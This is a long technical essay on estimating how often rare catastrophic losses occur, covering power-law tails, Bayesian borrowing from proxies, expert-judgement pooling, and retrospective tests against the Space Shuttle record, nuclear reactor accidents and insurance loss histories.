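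Many of the largest losses in the database are rounded, and courts may award billions that nobody pays in full. The study therefore also used a trimmed version of Hill's estimator, which leaves out a chosen number of the largest losses. In finance, trimming raised the index above 1 and cut the calculated insurance premium by up to 86%. Trimming protects the estimate from a few bad figures, but if the largest figures are correct, it removes the best evidence about the tail.

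### When another mechanism takes over

The physicist Didier Sornette argues that some extreme events, which he calls dragon kings, are larger or more frequent than the curve that describes smaller events predicts. He attributes them to a mechanism that operates only in large events, such as a feedback in which damage causes more damage. His standard example is Paris, which is far bigger than the sizes of other French cities would suggest. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette also reported that runaway disasters form a separate regime in the costs and radiation releases of nuclear accidents.

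A second mechanism that causes only large losses can easily go unnoticed. Suppose that the proxy in the running example also produces a loss above $100bn once in 200 years through such a mechanism. Losses above $100bn would then occur about once in 160 years instead of once in 840. Yet 82% of 40-year records would contain no loss from this mechanism, and the 12 smaller losses would fit their power law as well as before.

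Seeing one huge loss does not prove that a second mechanism exists either. With an index of 1.2, the largest of 12 losses above $1bn will exceed $50bn by chance about 10% of the time. Clauset and Woodard's result for 11 September supports the same conclusion with better data. A convincing case for a dragon king therefore needs evidence of a cause, such as earlier damage to a reactor making its cooling fail. Sornette thinks such mechanisms sometimes give warning signs, which would make dragon kings more predictable than other extreme events, but a loss record alone seldom contains these signs.

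### Why unknown parameters make the tail heavier

The second limit remains even if a single power law is exactly right, because nobody knows its index. Errors in the index do not cancel out, because an index that is 0.35 too high understates the frequency of severe losses by more than one that is 0.35 too low overstates it. The average of once in 170 years and once in 4,200 years is once in about 330 years, well above the best estimate of once in 840.

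The economist Martin Weitzman developed the general argument in a 2009 article on climate catastrophes. If losses follow a normal distribution but the analyst must estimate its spread from n observations, predictions for the next loss should follow a Student t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The Student t has a power-law tail with an index of n − 1, which is fatter than the normal distribution's tail. More data make it thinner, but no finite amount makes it as thin as the normal tail.

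For a power law the effect is stronger. In the running example, the analyst can average the curve over all possible values of the index, weighting each by how well it explains the 12 losses. With a common neutral starting assumption, in which the prior weight on each index α is proportional to 1/α, the result is

P(X > x | X > 1) = (1 + ln(x)/10)^(−12),

where x is in billions of dollars and the 10 is the sum of the logarithms. A loss above $100bn then occurs about once in 310 years instead of 840, and one above $1tn about once in 1,800 years instead of 13,000. This curve falls more slowly than any power law, so the expected loss is infinite even though the best estimate of the index is above 1. The calculation leaves a 30% chance that the index is 1 or less.

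Weitzman drew the stronger conclusion, often called the dismal theorem, that under his assumptions society should be willing to pay an unlimited amount to avoid a catastrophe. This depends on losses having no bound and on how people value outcomes near total ruin. A maximum loss makes the amount finite, but the amount can then depend mainly on that maximum, as with the cyber losses. The result also depends on the prior, because ruling out very low indices in advance gives a thinner tail. The shorter return period for a $100bn loss comes from averaging frequencies over the indices that are plausible given the 12 losses, and does not require losses to be unbounded.

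## Weighting proxies against each other and against a short record

So far, each of the proxy's 12 losses has counted as much as a loss from the new risk. An analyst who doubts that the proxy is fully relevant can give its losses less weight than direct observations. Actuaries and clinical trial statisticians have both developed methods for this, and for loss frequencies the two methods are almost the same calculation.

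### The actuaries' credibility formula

Insurers face the same problem with ordinary customers. A policyholder's own claims are the most relevant evidence about that policyholder, but there are few of them. Claims from everyone in the same class are plentiful but less relevant. The textbook chapter *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* gives the usual compromise:

estimate = Z · (own rate) + (1 − Z) · (class rate), with Z = w / (w + k).

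Here w is the amount of experience with the risk itself, in years or units of exposure. The constant k is the average variance of one year's results for a single risk, divided by the variance of the true rates across risks. When w equals k, the risk's own rate and the class rate get equal weight. k is larger when yearly results are noisier and smaller when the true rates differ more between risks.

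The chapter has data on 2,000 policyholders, who made an average of 0.86 claims each over five years. If they all had the same Poisson rate, the variance of their claim counts would also be about 0.86. The actual variance was 1.14, and the extra 0.28 measures how much their true rates differ. So k is about 3.1 five-year periods, and Z for one such period is 24%. A policyholder with no claims in five years should therefore expect 0.65 claims in the next five, rather than the average of 0.86.

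A short record gets much less weight when losses are rare. Under the Poisson model, the variance of a single risk's yearly loss count equals its rate μ. If true rates typically differ from the average by as much as the average itself, k is μ/μ², or 1/μ. For a once-a-century loss, k is 100 years, and three loss-free years lower the estimate by only 3%.

Calculating k requires data on many comparable risks. One exercise in the chapter has only two policyholders, with yearly claims of 3, 0, 0 and 3, 0, 3, and the formula gives an impossible variance of −0.5 between their true rates. For a new product with no claims, the insurance-pricing blog Burning Cost recommends taking k and the class rate from a similar portfolio, such as home contents for a new gadget policy. This assumes that gadget cover differs from home contents cover about as much as existing home contents schemes differ from each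 other.

### Discounting each borrowed observation

In 2000 the statisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed the power prior, which lets a clinical trial borrow patients from earlier trials. It raises the likelihood of the old data, meaning their probability under each possible rate λ, to a power a between 0 and 1:

p(λ | old data) ∝ p₀(λ) · L(λ | old data)^a,

where p₀ is the analyst's distribution before seeing any data and a is the discount weight. At a weight of 0, as *The scale transformed power prior for use with historical data* (2021) explains, only p₀ is left.

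In the running example, the likelihood of 12 losses in 40 years is proportional to λ^12 · e^(−40λ). Raising this to the power a gives λ^(12a) · e^(−40aλ), which is the likelihood of 12a losses in 40a years. A weight of a = 0.25 therefore makes the proxy's record count as 3 losses in 10 years.

A gamma distribution, Gamma(α, β), makes the updating easy because it behaves like a record of α losses in β years. Its mean is α/β and its standard deviation is √α/β. A common neutral starting point is Gamma(0.5, 0), or half a loss in no years. Adding the discounted proxy and the new risk's three loss-free years gives

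mean = (0.5 + 12a) / (40a + 3), standard deviation = √(0.5 + 12a) / (40a + 3).

| Discount weight | Proxy counts as | Mean rate a year | Standard deviation | Chance that the rate is below 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 losses in 40 years | 0.29 | 0.08 | almost zero |
| 0.25 | 3 losses in 10 years | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.6 losses in 2 years | 0.22 | 0.21 | 11% |
| 0 | nothing | 0.17 | 0.24 | 33% |

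Suppose the new risk's true rate is 0.03, a tenth of the proxy's. The mean is then almost ten times too high at full weight and still seven times too high at a weight of 0.05. Discounting makes the estimate less certain but hardly corrects a biased proxy, because 0.6 losses in 2 years is the same rate as 12 in 40. The mean falls only because the three loss-free years count for relatively more. At a weight of 0, the mean of 0.17 is the starting half-loss divided by three years, so starting with a whole loss would have doubled it.

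An analyst who has reason to think the new risk is safer has to adjust the rate itself, using the factor c from λ_new = c · λ_proxy. If c is 0.1, the proxy's 40 years count as 400 years of the new risk. A discount weight of 0.25 reduces this record to 3 losses in 100 years, and the mean after three loss-free years is 0.034. If c is wrong, the estimate will be wrong by nearly the same factor, so the analyst still needs a discount weight to express doubt about c.

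The power prior also fits the credibility formula. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* shows that updating a gamma distribution on Poisson counts gives exactly the credibility estimate, with k equal to β. In the running example, k is therefore 40a, where a is the discount weight. The new risk's own record gets 7% of the weight if the analyst fully trusts the proxy (a = 1) and 60% if a = 0.05.

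### What can set the weight

Statisticians have tried to estimate the discount weight from the data. The analyst gives the weight its own probability distribution and updates it according to how well the old and new data agree. The running example has too little direct evidence for this. The probability of three loss-free years is 40% at a discount weight of either 1 or 0.25, and 36% at 0.05, so the record is little help in distinguishing between these weights.

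More data do not fully solve the problem. *ANPP* (2024) describes a proof that the learned weight converges to zero if the two datasets differ at all. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) reports that the weight does not converge to 1 even when the datasets agree perfectly. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) derives a formula that gives fully compatible data a weight of 1, but the analyst still has to determine how compatible the data are.

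When there are no direct losses, the weight can come from evidence about how much similar risks differ. Chen and Ibrahim worked out the connection in 2006. A simple approximate version for loss rates is

a = 1 / (1 + N·δ²),

where N is the number of losses in the proxy's record and δ is the standard deviation of the difference between the logarithms of the two rates. The logarithm of a rate based on N losses has a variance of about 1/N, and doubt about relevance adds δ². The formula finds the smaller record of aN losses that would be equally uncertain.

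If the new risk's rate typically differs from the proxy's by a factor of two, δ is ln 2, or 0.69, and the weight for 12 losses is 0.15. A weight of 0.25 implies a typical difference of a factor of 1.6, and a weight of 0.05 implies a factor of 3.5. The formula limits the discounted number of losses to 1/δ², so a proxy whose rate is typically off by a factor of two counts as at most about two direct losses, even if its record contains thousands.

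The new risk's smaller losses can also help to estimate its rate. If the proxy's power law holds down to $100m, it implies about 4.8 losses above that size a year, or 14 in three years. If the new risk has had only two in that time, its rate is probably well below the proxy's. The smaller losses can help to set c as well as a, though this assumes that the ratio of small losses to large ones is the same for both risks.

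### Using several proxies to measure how much risks differ

A hierarchical model estimates the differences between risks from the proxies themselves. It assumes that each proxy i has its own true rate λ_i, and that the logarithms of these rates come from a common normal distribution:

ln λ_i ~ Normal(m, τ²).

The model estimates the average m and the spread τ from the data, then predicts the rate of another risk drawn from the same distribution. Clinical statisticians call such a prediction a meta-analytic-predictive prior. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials using External Controls* (2025) describes one for patients' outcomes, using log-odds instead of log rates. According to *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019), the differences between past trials determine the discount, so statisticians don't have to choose it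 separately.

Suppose the running example had five proxies with accurately known rates of 0.075, 0.15, 0.30, 0.60 and 1.2 a year. Their geometric mean is 0.30, and one standard deviation on the logarithmic scale is about a factor of three. The model's 95% range for the new risk runs from about 0.01 to 8 a year, partly because five proxies are too few to measure the spread well. Even with enough proxies to know the spread exactly, the range would still be 0.035 to 2.6.

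Three loss-free years are more informative here than they would be with a single trusted proxy, because they make the highest rates very unlikely. Updating on them lowers the upper end of the range to about 0.65 a year, the lower end to about 0.004, and the middle estimate from 0.30 to 0.12.

Hierarchical models are sensitive to proxies that do not belong with the others. *Nonparametric Bayesian approach for dynamic borrowing of historical control data* (2024) warns that a few dissimilar sources distort the average and pull the estimate towards it. If four proxies had rates of 0.30 and a fifth had 0.003, the geometric mean would fall to 0.12. The model also assumes that the new risk comes from the same distribution as the proxies, and nobody can check that assumption if the new risk is unlike anything before it.

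### Priors that can drop the proxy

In 2014, Schmidli and colleagues proposed a safeguard: mixing the distribution based on old data with a vague one that ignores those data. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) describes the two as competing models, with the vague model's weight reflecting scepticism about the old data. The weights change automatically as new data arrive, depending on how well each model predicted them (*Bayesian leveraging of historical control data for a clinical trial*, 2019).

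In the running example, the analyst might give the proxy a 50% chance of being relevant. The other 50% could go to a vague distribution that also averages 0.30 losses a year but carries only as much information as half an observed loss. The proxy's probability of being relevant falls to 40% after three loss-free years, and would fall to 14% after ten and 2% after twenty. With a robust prior, a misleading proxy therefore eventually loses its weight, but too slowly to help with a three-year record.

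A careless choice of the vague distribution can reverse this result. If that distribution averages 10 losses a year, three loss-free years raise the proxy's probability from 50% to 76%, because such years are less likely under the vague distribution than under the proxy. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) examines how to choose these settings.

### Averaging rates that differ a thousandfold

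Analysts sometimes combine separate estimates from two proxies or two experts. Suppose one puts the yearly rate at 1 in 10 and the other at 1 in 10,000. Their arithmetic mean is about 1 in 20, while their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1 in 316.

Basic probability supports using the arithmetic mean. If each estimate has a 50% chance of being right, the chance of a loss next year is half of 1/10 plus half of 1/10,000, or about 1 in 20. An insurer needs this figure to calculate an expected loss, so the return periods for a $100bn loss had to be averaged as frequencies. The weights can then change with experience. After 30 loss-free years, the higher rate is much less plausible and the weighted average falls to about 1 in 206. After only three, it falls to 1 in 23.

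Critics can object that the arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the higher estimate, so one alarmist or one badly chosen proxy can determine the result. If the lower estimate fell to 1 in a million, the mean would still be 1 in 20.

The geometric mean makes sense if both figures are noisy measurements of the same rate, with errors that multiply the rate rather than add to it, so that an estimate ten times too high cancels one ten times too low. It also gives the same answer whether we average rates or return periods. The arithmetic mean of 10 and 10,000 years is 5,005 years, but averaging the corresponding annual rates gives a return period of about 20 years. The geometric mean can badly understate the danger, however, if the two figures come from rival theories. A theory that implies a rate of 1 in 10 may be wrong, but a low estimate from another theory can't cancel its error as it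 could a measurement error.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, cite two further arguments for geometric pooling of whole distributions. First, it is "externally Bayesian", which means that updating each expert's distribution on new evidence and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. Second, if every expert considers two events independent, the pooled distribution does too. Arithmetic pooling lacks the second property. If the two rates above are yearly chances of failure at each of two sites, arithmetic pooling gives a chance of about 1 in 200 that both fail, twice what independence would imply. This is not necessarily a defect, because if the analyst doesn't know which expert is right, a failure at one site is evidence for the higher rate and so makes a failure at the other more likely.

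Experts usually give ranges as well as single figures, and averaging the ends of those ranges is a separate mistake. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example in which one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities keeps both ranges and shows that the experts disagree. Burning Cost likewise advises insurers to widen the prior when underwriters disagree.

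### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Equal weights are hard to defend if some experts judge uncertainty much better than others. In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, which weights experts by their performance. *Reserving and Capital Setting*, from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, recommends this kind of structured expert judgement for emerging risks with no data and no model, and mentions cyber accumulation as one use.

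The experts first answer calibration questions from their own field, whose answers they don't know but the analyst does or soon will. For each question they usually give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. As Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and Kok (2024), in *Using the classical model for structured expert judgment to estimate extremes*, describe, the analyst compares these probabilities, p_i, with the shares of true answers that fell into each interval, s_i, using

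2N · Σ s_i · ln(s_i / p_i),

where N is the number of questions. A chi-squared test turns the result into a p-value, which is the expert's score for statistical accuracy. With 20 questions, an expert with 1, 9, 9 and 1 answers in the four intervals gets the maximum score of 1. An expert with 3, 7, 7 and 3 gets about 0.10, and one with 5 in each gets about 0.00014.

Each expert's weight is their accuracy score multiplied by an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. Experts whose accuracy score falls below a threshold, often 5%, get no weight. The analyst then uses the weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the questions that nobody can answer.

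Most experts do badly on the accuracy test. Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions, and about three quarters of the experts scored below 5%. Combining experts' distributions can still work well. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. The average of their median guesses was 533, but the medians of the combined distributions were close to 200, with or without performance weights.

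### What the validation studies found

Researchers usually cannot observe the quantities these studies estimate, so they test the method on the calibration questions. They calculate weights from some of the questions and check the combined forecast on the rest. Colson and Cooke used 80% of the questions to set the weights and found that performance weighting scored better than equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later found the same in 42 of 49.

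Performance weighting had a better combined score than equal weighting because its ranges were narrower. Its statistical accuracy was lower, with an average score of 0.43 on the held-out questions in the 49 studies, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. It may therefore be a poor choice for estimating severe losses, because a narrower range can leave out the worst cases.

Performance weights also accounted for only a small part of the improvement in central estimates. Cooke and colleagues report that averaging the experts' medians gave errors typically 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted forecasts and 1.46 times as large as those of an equally weighted combination of their full distributions. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining full distributions, and performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%.

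Earlier checks gave mixed results. Robert Clemen removed one question at a time and found that performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none in a later analysis of 40. Colson and Cooke object that removing single questions biases the test against performance weighting, because it shifts weight towards experts who did badly on the removed question. The objection is sound, but Cooke invented performance weighting and co-wrote both favourable reviews. Those reviews judge the method mainly by the scoring system it uses to weight experts.

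The evidence that experts differ in skill is stronger. For each of the 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues created 1,000 scrambled panels by randomly exchanging answers between the experts. The real panel's average accuracy exceeded 95% of the scrambled panels' averages in 20 studies, whereas this would be expected in only two or three if differences in performance were due to luck alone.

### Why this skill may not carry over to catastrophes

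Calibration questions have known answers, so they are usually about ordinary events. Rongen and colleagues asked seven experts about floods on tributaries of the Meuse, a river that flows through Belgium and the Netherlands. The researchers weighted the experts by how well they estimated the flow that each tributary exceeds about once in 10 years, then used those weights to combine their estimates of the flow that it exceeds about once in 1,000 years. Two experts received most of the weight. The method assumes that people who judge ordinary floods well also judge extreme ones well.

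That is plausible for rivers, but the same paper notes that a river basin may respond differently to extreme rainfall. In July 2021 the Meuse reached its highest recorded flow at Borgharen, on the Dutch border. The existing flood model had simulated 50,000 years of summer flows without exceeding it. An expert could know the 10-year floods well and still miss the possibility of such an extreme flood, as the model did.

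Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the validation results might not extend to the quantities of interest if experts' scores depend on circumstances specific to the calibration questions. Rongen's dissertation, *Evidence-Based Expert Judgment in Flood Risk*, found that the accuracy of expert judgement depends on the type of quantity. The scores test only whether answers fall within 5% and 95% limits, and ten or twenty questions are enough for a rough test. By the rule of three, testing an expert's 1-in-1,000 probabilities would take about 3,000 such forecasts without a single event.

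For a new risk, calibration questions could be closer to the judgement the analyst needs, which in the running example is the factor c between the proxy's rate and the new risk's. The analyst could ask experts about earlier pairs of technologies, such as how the accident rate of the first jet airliners compared with that of propeller aircraft. Experts who judged those ratios well would have shown some of the relevant skill. But few such pairs have good records, and experts may already know the answers to the famous ones.

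## How past proxy estimates fared against later events

Waiting is a weak way to check an estimate of a rare loss. If an analyst puts a loss at once in 200 years and is right, the chance of 20 years without one is 90%. If the true rate is once in 40 years, the chance is still 61%. Two loss-free decades therefore favour the lower rate by only 0.90/0.61, or about 1.5 to 1. After T loss-free years the ratio is

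e^(T/40 − T/200) = e^(0.02T),

which reaches 20 to 1 only after 150 years. A loss is stronger evidence. The chance of at least one in 20 years is 10% at the lower rate and 39% at the higher one, a ratio of about 4 to 1, but that still leaves plenty of room for bad luck.

A method is easier to check than a single estimate. Suppose analysts have used one method to put 50 unrelated risks at 1 in 200 a year each. Over 20 years, these should produce about 5 losses in total, or 25 if every true rate is 1 in 40. If analysts reject the method at ten or more losses, they will reject a sound method 3% of the time and almost never miss the fivefold error. This test requires the losses to be independent, and few organisations keep 50 old estimates to compare with what happened.

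### Hiding the record

A quicker test uses a once-new risk that now has its own loss record. The tester hides that record, asks analysts to estimate the frequency of severe losses from proxies that were available when the risk was new, and then compares the estimate with the record.

Researchers have tested single steps of the procedure, as Hirsch did with river flows and Colson and Cooke did with experts' answers. Published tests of a whole proxy estimate for severe losses, from the choice of proxy to the final frequency, are hard to find.

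The FAA's launch figures allow a rough test of an earlier estimate. In 2005 the agency put the failure rate of newcomers' rockets at 73%. At that rate, about 49 of the 67 flights in its 2025 draft would have failed, but only 19 did. The comparison is imperfect because the FAA had changed its definition of a newcomer and the two sets may share some flights. A proper test would require settling the definition before anyone looked at the outcomes.

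Launch records can also be used to check the main alternative to proxies, probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers estimate the chance that each part fails and combine these chances into a figure for the whole system. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* reports that new launch vehicles have failed significantly more often on their early flights than such assessments predicted. According to the paper, this is because the assessments typically describe a mature vehicle, after tests and flights have exposed many of the early faults. It therefore proposes starting from historical launch records instead. This should correct the known error, but the new method's predictions can only be tested against launches outside those records.

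Hidden-record tests have two weaknesses. Analysts already know roughly how safe airliners turned out to be, and may choose proxies that lead to the right answer. The choice of risks can also bias the result. For example, analysts might correctly estimate the frequency of 100 risks that each cause a loss once in 50 years on average. If the tester keeps only risks with at least two losses in 40 years, because the others have too few to compare, about 19 remain. Those 19 average one loss every 17 years, so the correct estimates look almost three times too low.

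### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch because hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

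The Shuttle's own record was too short to support the managers' figure. The Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before *Challenger*'s last flight, and by the rule of three, that excluded only loss rates above 1 in 8.

The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had used all earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets as a proxy and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman removed the failures that designers find and fix on a rocket's first few flights, which gave about 1 in 50 for mature rockets. He thought that special care with parts and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Because a Shuttle had two boosters, he doubled each rate to get the chance of a booster failure per Shuttle flight.

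NASA objected to the proxy in a document from February 1985, almost a year before the accident. It said that the older rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". The first part of this objection is reasonable, since engineers inspect crewed rockets more carefully. But to lower the failure rate from 1 in 25 to 1 in 100,000, that extra care would have to prevent all but one in 4,000 failures, and NASA supported this with engineering judgement instead of a record. Feynman also noticed that NASA itself appealed to history in the same document by citing its past successes with crewed flight.

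The Shuttle made 135 flights before it retired in 2011, and two of them, or 1 in 68, ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers' estimate had been right, and 39% if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 had been right.

The proxy concerned the boosters alone, so its test is their record. The 135 flights used 270 boosters, one of which destroyed a Shuttle.

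| Assumed failure rate per booster | Expected failures in 270 | Chance of one or none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 25 (all older rockets) | 10.8 | 0.02% |
| 1 in 50 (mature rockets) | 5.4 | 3% |
| 1 in 100 (special care) | 2.7 | 25% |

The unadjusted proxy was clearly too pessimistic. The record is consistent with the adjusted figure of 1 in 100, but also with much lower rates. NASA redesigned the boosters after the accident, so the 270 boosters flown are not a single series. One of the 50 with the original design failed, which happens to match the rate of 1 in 50 for mature rockets. None of the 220 redesigned boosters destroyed a Shuttle. Feynman's adjustment deserves less credit as a forecast than Ullian's count, because Feynman made it knowing that a booster had just failed.

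The second loss had a different cause. In 2003 *Columbia* broke up during re-entry because insulating foam from the external fuel tank had struck its wing during launch. No count of booster failures could have included this cause. Feynman had examined the boosters, main engines and electronics, and noted that nobody had made a similar study of the orbiter or the external tank.

Estimates of the failure probability of the Space Shuttle's main engines also differed widely: 1 in 10,000 from the manufacturer's engineers, 1 in 300 from NASA's own engineers, 1 in 100,000 from NASA's managers, and 1 or 2 in 100 from an independent consultant. No Shuttle was lost to an engine failure in 135 flights over 30 years. If the estimates are read as chances of losing a Shuttle per flight, the probability of that record was 99.9% at 1 in 100,000, 64% at 1 in 300, and still 26% at the consultant's lower figure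 of 1 in 100. The record therefore cannot show whether NASA's engineers or its managers were right about the engines, although their estimates differed more than 300-fold.

Test data were more informative. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of these failures in the first half. Feynman guessed that at least one unexpected failure would occur in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implied a failure rate of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. He did not assume that every such failure would destroy the Shuttle, which could abort its mission safely on two engines. The later record neither confirms nor contradicts his estimate.

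### Reactor accidents

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, a probabilistic risk assessment sponsored by American nuclear regulators, estimated that nuclear power plants would have one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, with a 90% interval that extended a factor of five either way. In *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981) inferred from what insurers charged that there would be about one serious accident in 400 reactor-years, a rate 50 times higher.

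Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that AI developers should have to insure against catastrophes. He cites the premium study as evidence that insurers were more accurate than the government's experts, and says it shows that insurers' advance estimates were accurate over the long run. The study does not support this because of how it reached its figure.

Chernick and colleagues started from the idea that a premium must cover expected losses and expenses. Rearranging their formula for the premium gives the yearly probability of a maximum loss:

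P = R · F · (1 − N) / (S · A).

Here R is the yearly premium per reactor, F is the share of all losses that comes from maximum events, N is the share of the premium that pays for expenses, and S is the most the insurer would pay. A adjusts for investment income, refunds and similar features. For the main commercial property policy, R started at $1m, F was 75%, N was 30% and S was $300m. Without the adjustment, that gives

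1 × 0.75 × 0.70 / 300 = 0.00175,

or 1 in 571. The highest premium, $1.75m, gives 1 in 327.

After adjustments, the property policies implied between 1 in 622 and 1 in 307, and the liability policies between 1 in 571 and 1 in 219. Premiums at two mutual insurers, owned by the power companies, implied much wider ranges, from 1 in 2,173 to 1 in 64. These insurers could demand extra premiums after an accident, so their ordinary premiums were a weaker guide to the risk. Chernick and colleagues settled on 1 in 400 for the commercial insurers, with extremes of 1 in 750 and 1 in 200.

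Premiums normally include a margin above expected losses and expenses, and any margin left in the calculation makes the implied accident rate too high. The 30% deduction probably removed some of it, since the property insurers' actual expenses had averaged 16.5% of premiums. If the premium left after the deduction was still twice the expected losses, the implied rate would fall to 1 in 800. For the margin to explain the whole 50-fold gap, the remaining premium would have to be 50 times the expected losses.

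Some of the gap comes from comparing different events. The Reactor Safety Study counted core melts, but a property insurer can lose its full $300m without one. The study assumed that accidents with major property damage were much more likely than the ones it analysed.

The more serious problem is that the premiums dated from 1981, two years after the accident at Three Mile Island, and the calculation used the accident's cost. That accident accounted for almost all liability losses from reactors up to then, which is why F was 99% for liability policies. By early 1981, American reactors of the common light-water type had run for 517 reactor-years with one such accident. For the larger ones, the rate was one in 416 reactor-years. Anyone could have reached 1 in 400 by counting accidents and reactor-years, so the premiums are not evidence that insurers foresaw anything.

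An older calculation, made by Denenberg in 1973, comes closer to a forecast. He used the price of the last million dollars of liability cover to derive an accident probability of 1 in 1,700 per reactor-year. Chernick and colleagues rejected his method because power companies had to buy all the available cover, so the price of the last layer might have meant little to the insurer. Denenberg's figure gives a 26% chance of at least one accident in 517 reactor-years, compared with 2.6% for the Reactor Safety Study's figure. The accident therefore favours his estimate by about 10 to 1. But a single accident is weak evidence about the rate itself. The 95% interval runs from 1 in 93 to 1 in 20,400, which just includes the Reactor Safety Study's estimate.

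Near misses provided more evidence, but the estimate based on them was also disputed. NRC (1982), a notice from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reported an estimate of 1.7 to 4.5 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or one every 220 to 590 reactor-years. Much of its evidence came from three events, one of which was Three Mile Island, so it did not independently confirm the insurers' figure. According to NRC (1983), the nuclear industry's safety institute replied that the estimate was 30 times too high, which would mean about one accident every 7,000 to 18,000 reactor-years. The institute added the reactor-years up to 1982 but not the near misses of 1979 to 1982, which artificially lowered its rate. It also lowered the rate to account for repairs made after past accidents, which is fair when predicting future accidents but doesn't show that the estimate for the 1970s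 was wrong.

Trout says a retrospective study from 1992 demonstrates that the insurers had been more accurate, but the document he cites, Taylor's *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (1992), does not mention insurers or premiums. In this memorandum, Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff estimated the chance that each near miss from 1969 to 1990 would have led to core damage, then added up the chances for each year. A few events dominated the totals for the 1970s. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant made up 93% of the total for 1975, and a loss of cooling water at Rancho Seco made up 86% of the total for 1978. No event in the 1980s was as dangerous.

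The staff trusted this downward trend but warned that the absolute level had large uncertainties, partly because they had often used generic failure rates instead of figures for each plant. A comparison with the insurers would need the absolute level. The memorandum also suggests that 1 in 400 was becoming outdated. For example, it reports that improvements after Three Mile Island made an important backup cooling system between 5 and 100 times as reliable.

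About a hundred power reactors have operated in the United States for most of the time since 1981, roughly 4,000 reactor-years in total, without another severe core accident. At the insurers' rate of 1 in 400 reactor-years, there should have been about ten, and the chance of none is about 0.005%. At the Reactor Safety Study's rate of 1 in 20,000, the chance of none is 82%. The insurers' figure fit only the 1970s well, and the Reactor Safety Study's fit only the following decades, even though the study was based on plants of the 1970s.

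The American record is also compatible with 1 in 2,000, which is close to the worldwide rate of core melts, so it does not prove that the lower figure is right. Three of those melts happened together at Fukushima in 2011, in reactors of American design, after an earthquake and a tsunami. The near-miss data in Taylor's memorandum left out earthquakes and floods.

### Four insurance histories

Trout also compares how insurers dealt with cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. His main measure is the loss ratio, which is claims paid divided by premiums earned. He considers 40% to 60% a typical target. A ratio above 90% means the insurer charged too little or had unexpectedly high claims, and a ratio below 40% means it may have charged too much.

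| Risk | Event or period | Main figures | Trout's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, 2017 | About $3bn in insured losses; loss ratio of 32.4% | Insurers priced it well |
| Pandemic | COVID-19 | No loss ratios | Life insurers coped; cyber and business-interruption insurers had not foreseen their losses |
| Nuclear | Decades of insurance pools | Premiums implying 1 accident in 400 reactor-years; no loss ratio | Insurers priced it well |
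| Terrorism | 11 September 2001 | $32.5bn in insured losses; no loss ratio | Insurers had not foreseen it |

He concludes that insurers competently price risks they recognise, even when the probabilities are uncertain, but fail badly with risks they have not thought of. Life insurers, for example, had explicitly modelled pandemics. Business-interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns, and some discovered in court that their policies covered pandemics. Before September 2001, insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Afterwards, the price per dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

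Of the four risks, only cyber comes with numerical loss ratios, and these are weak evidence about catastrophes. By Trout's standard, the 2017 loss ratio of 32.4% suggests that cyber insurers charged too much that year. The ratio also stayed low partly because other insurers paid for NotPetya. The drug maker Merck alone claimed $1.4bn for that attack under property policies, not cyber ones. No event has tested estimates of the most extreme losses. Trout cites a 2023 estimate that the 1-in-250-year insured cyber loss in the United States is $30bn, ten times the insured cost of NotPetya.

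Policy limits make it even harder to learn about the tail from loss ratios. Suppose an insurer covers the proxy in the running example but pays at most L billion dollars for each event above $1bn. With a tail index α, its average payment in billions is

1 + (1 − L^(1−α)) / (α − 1).

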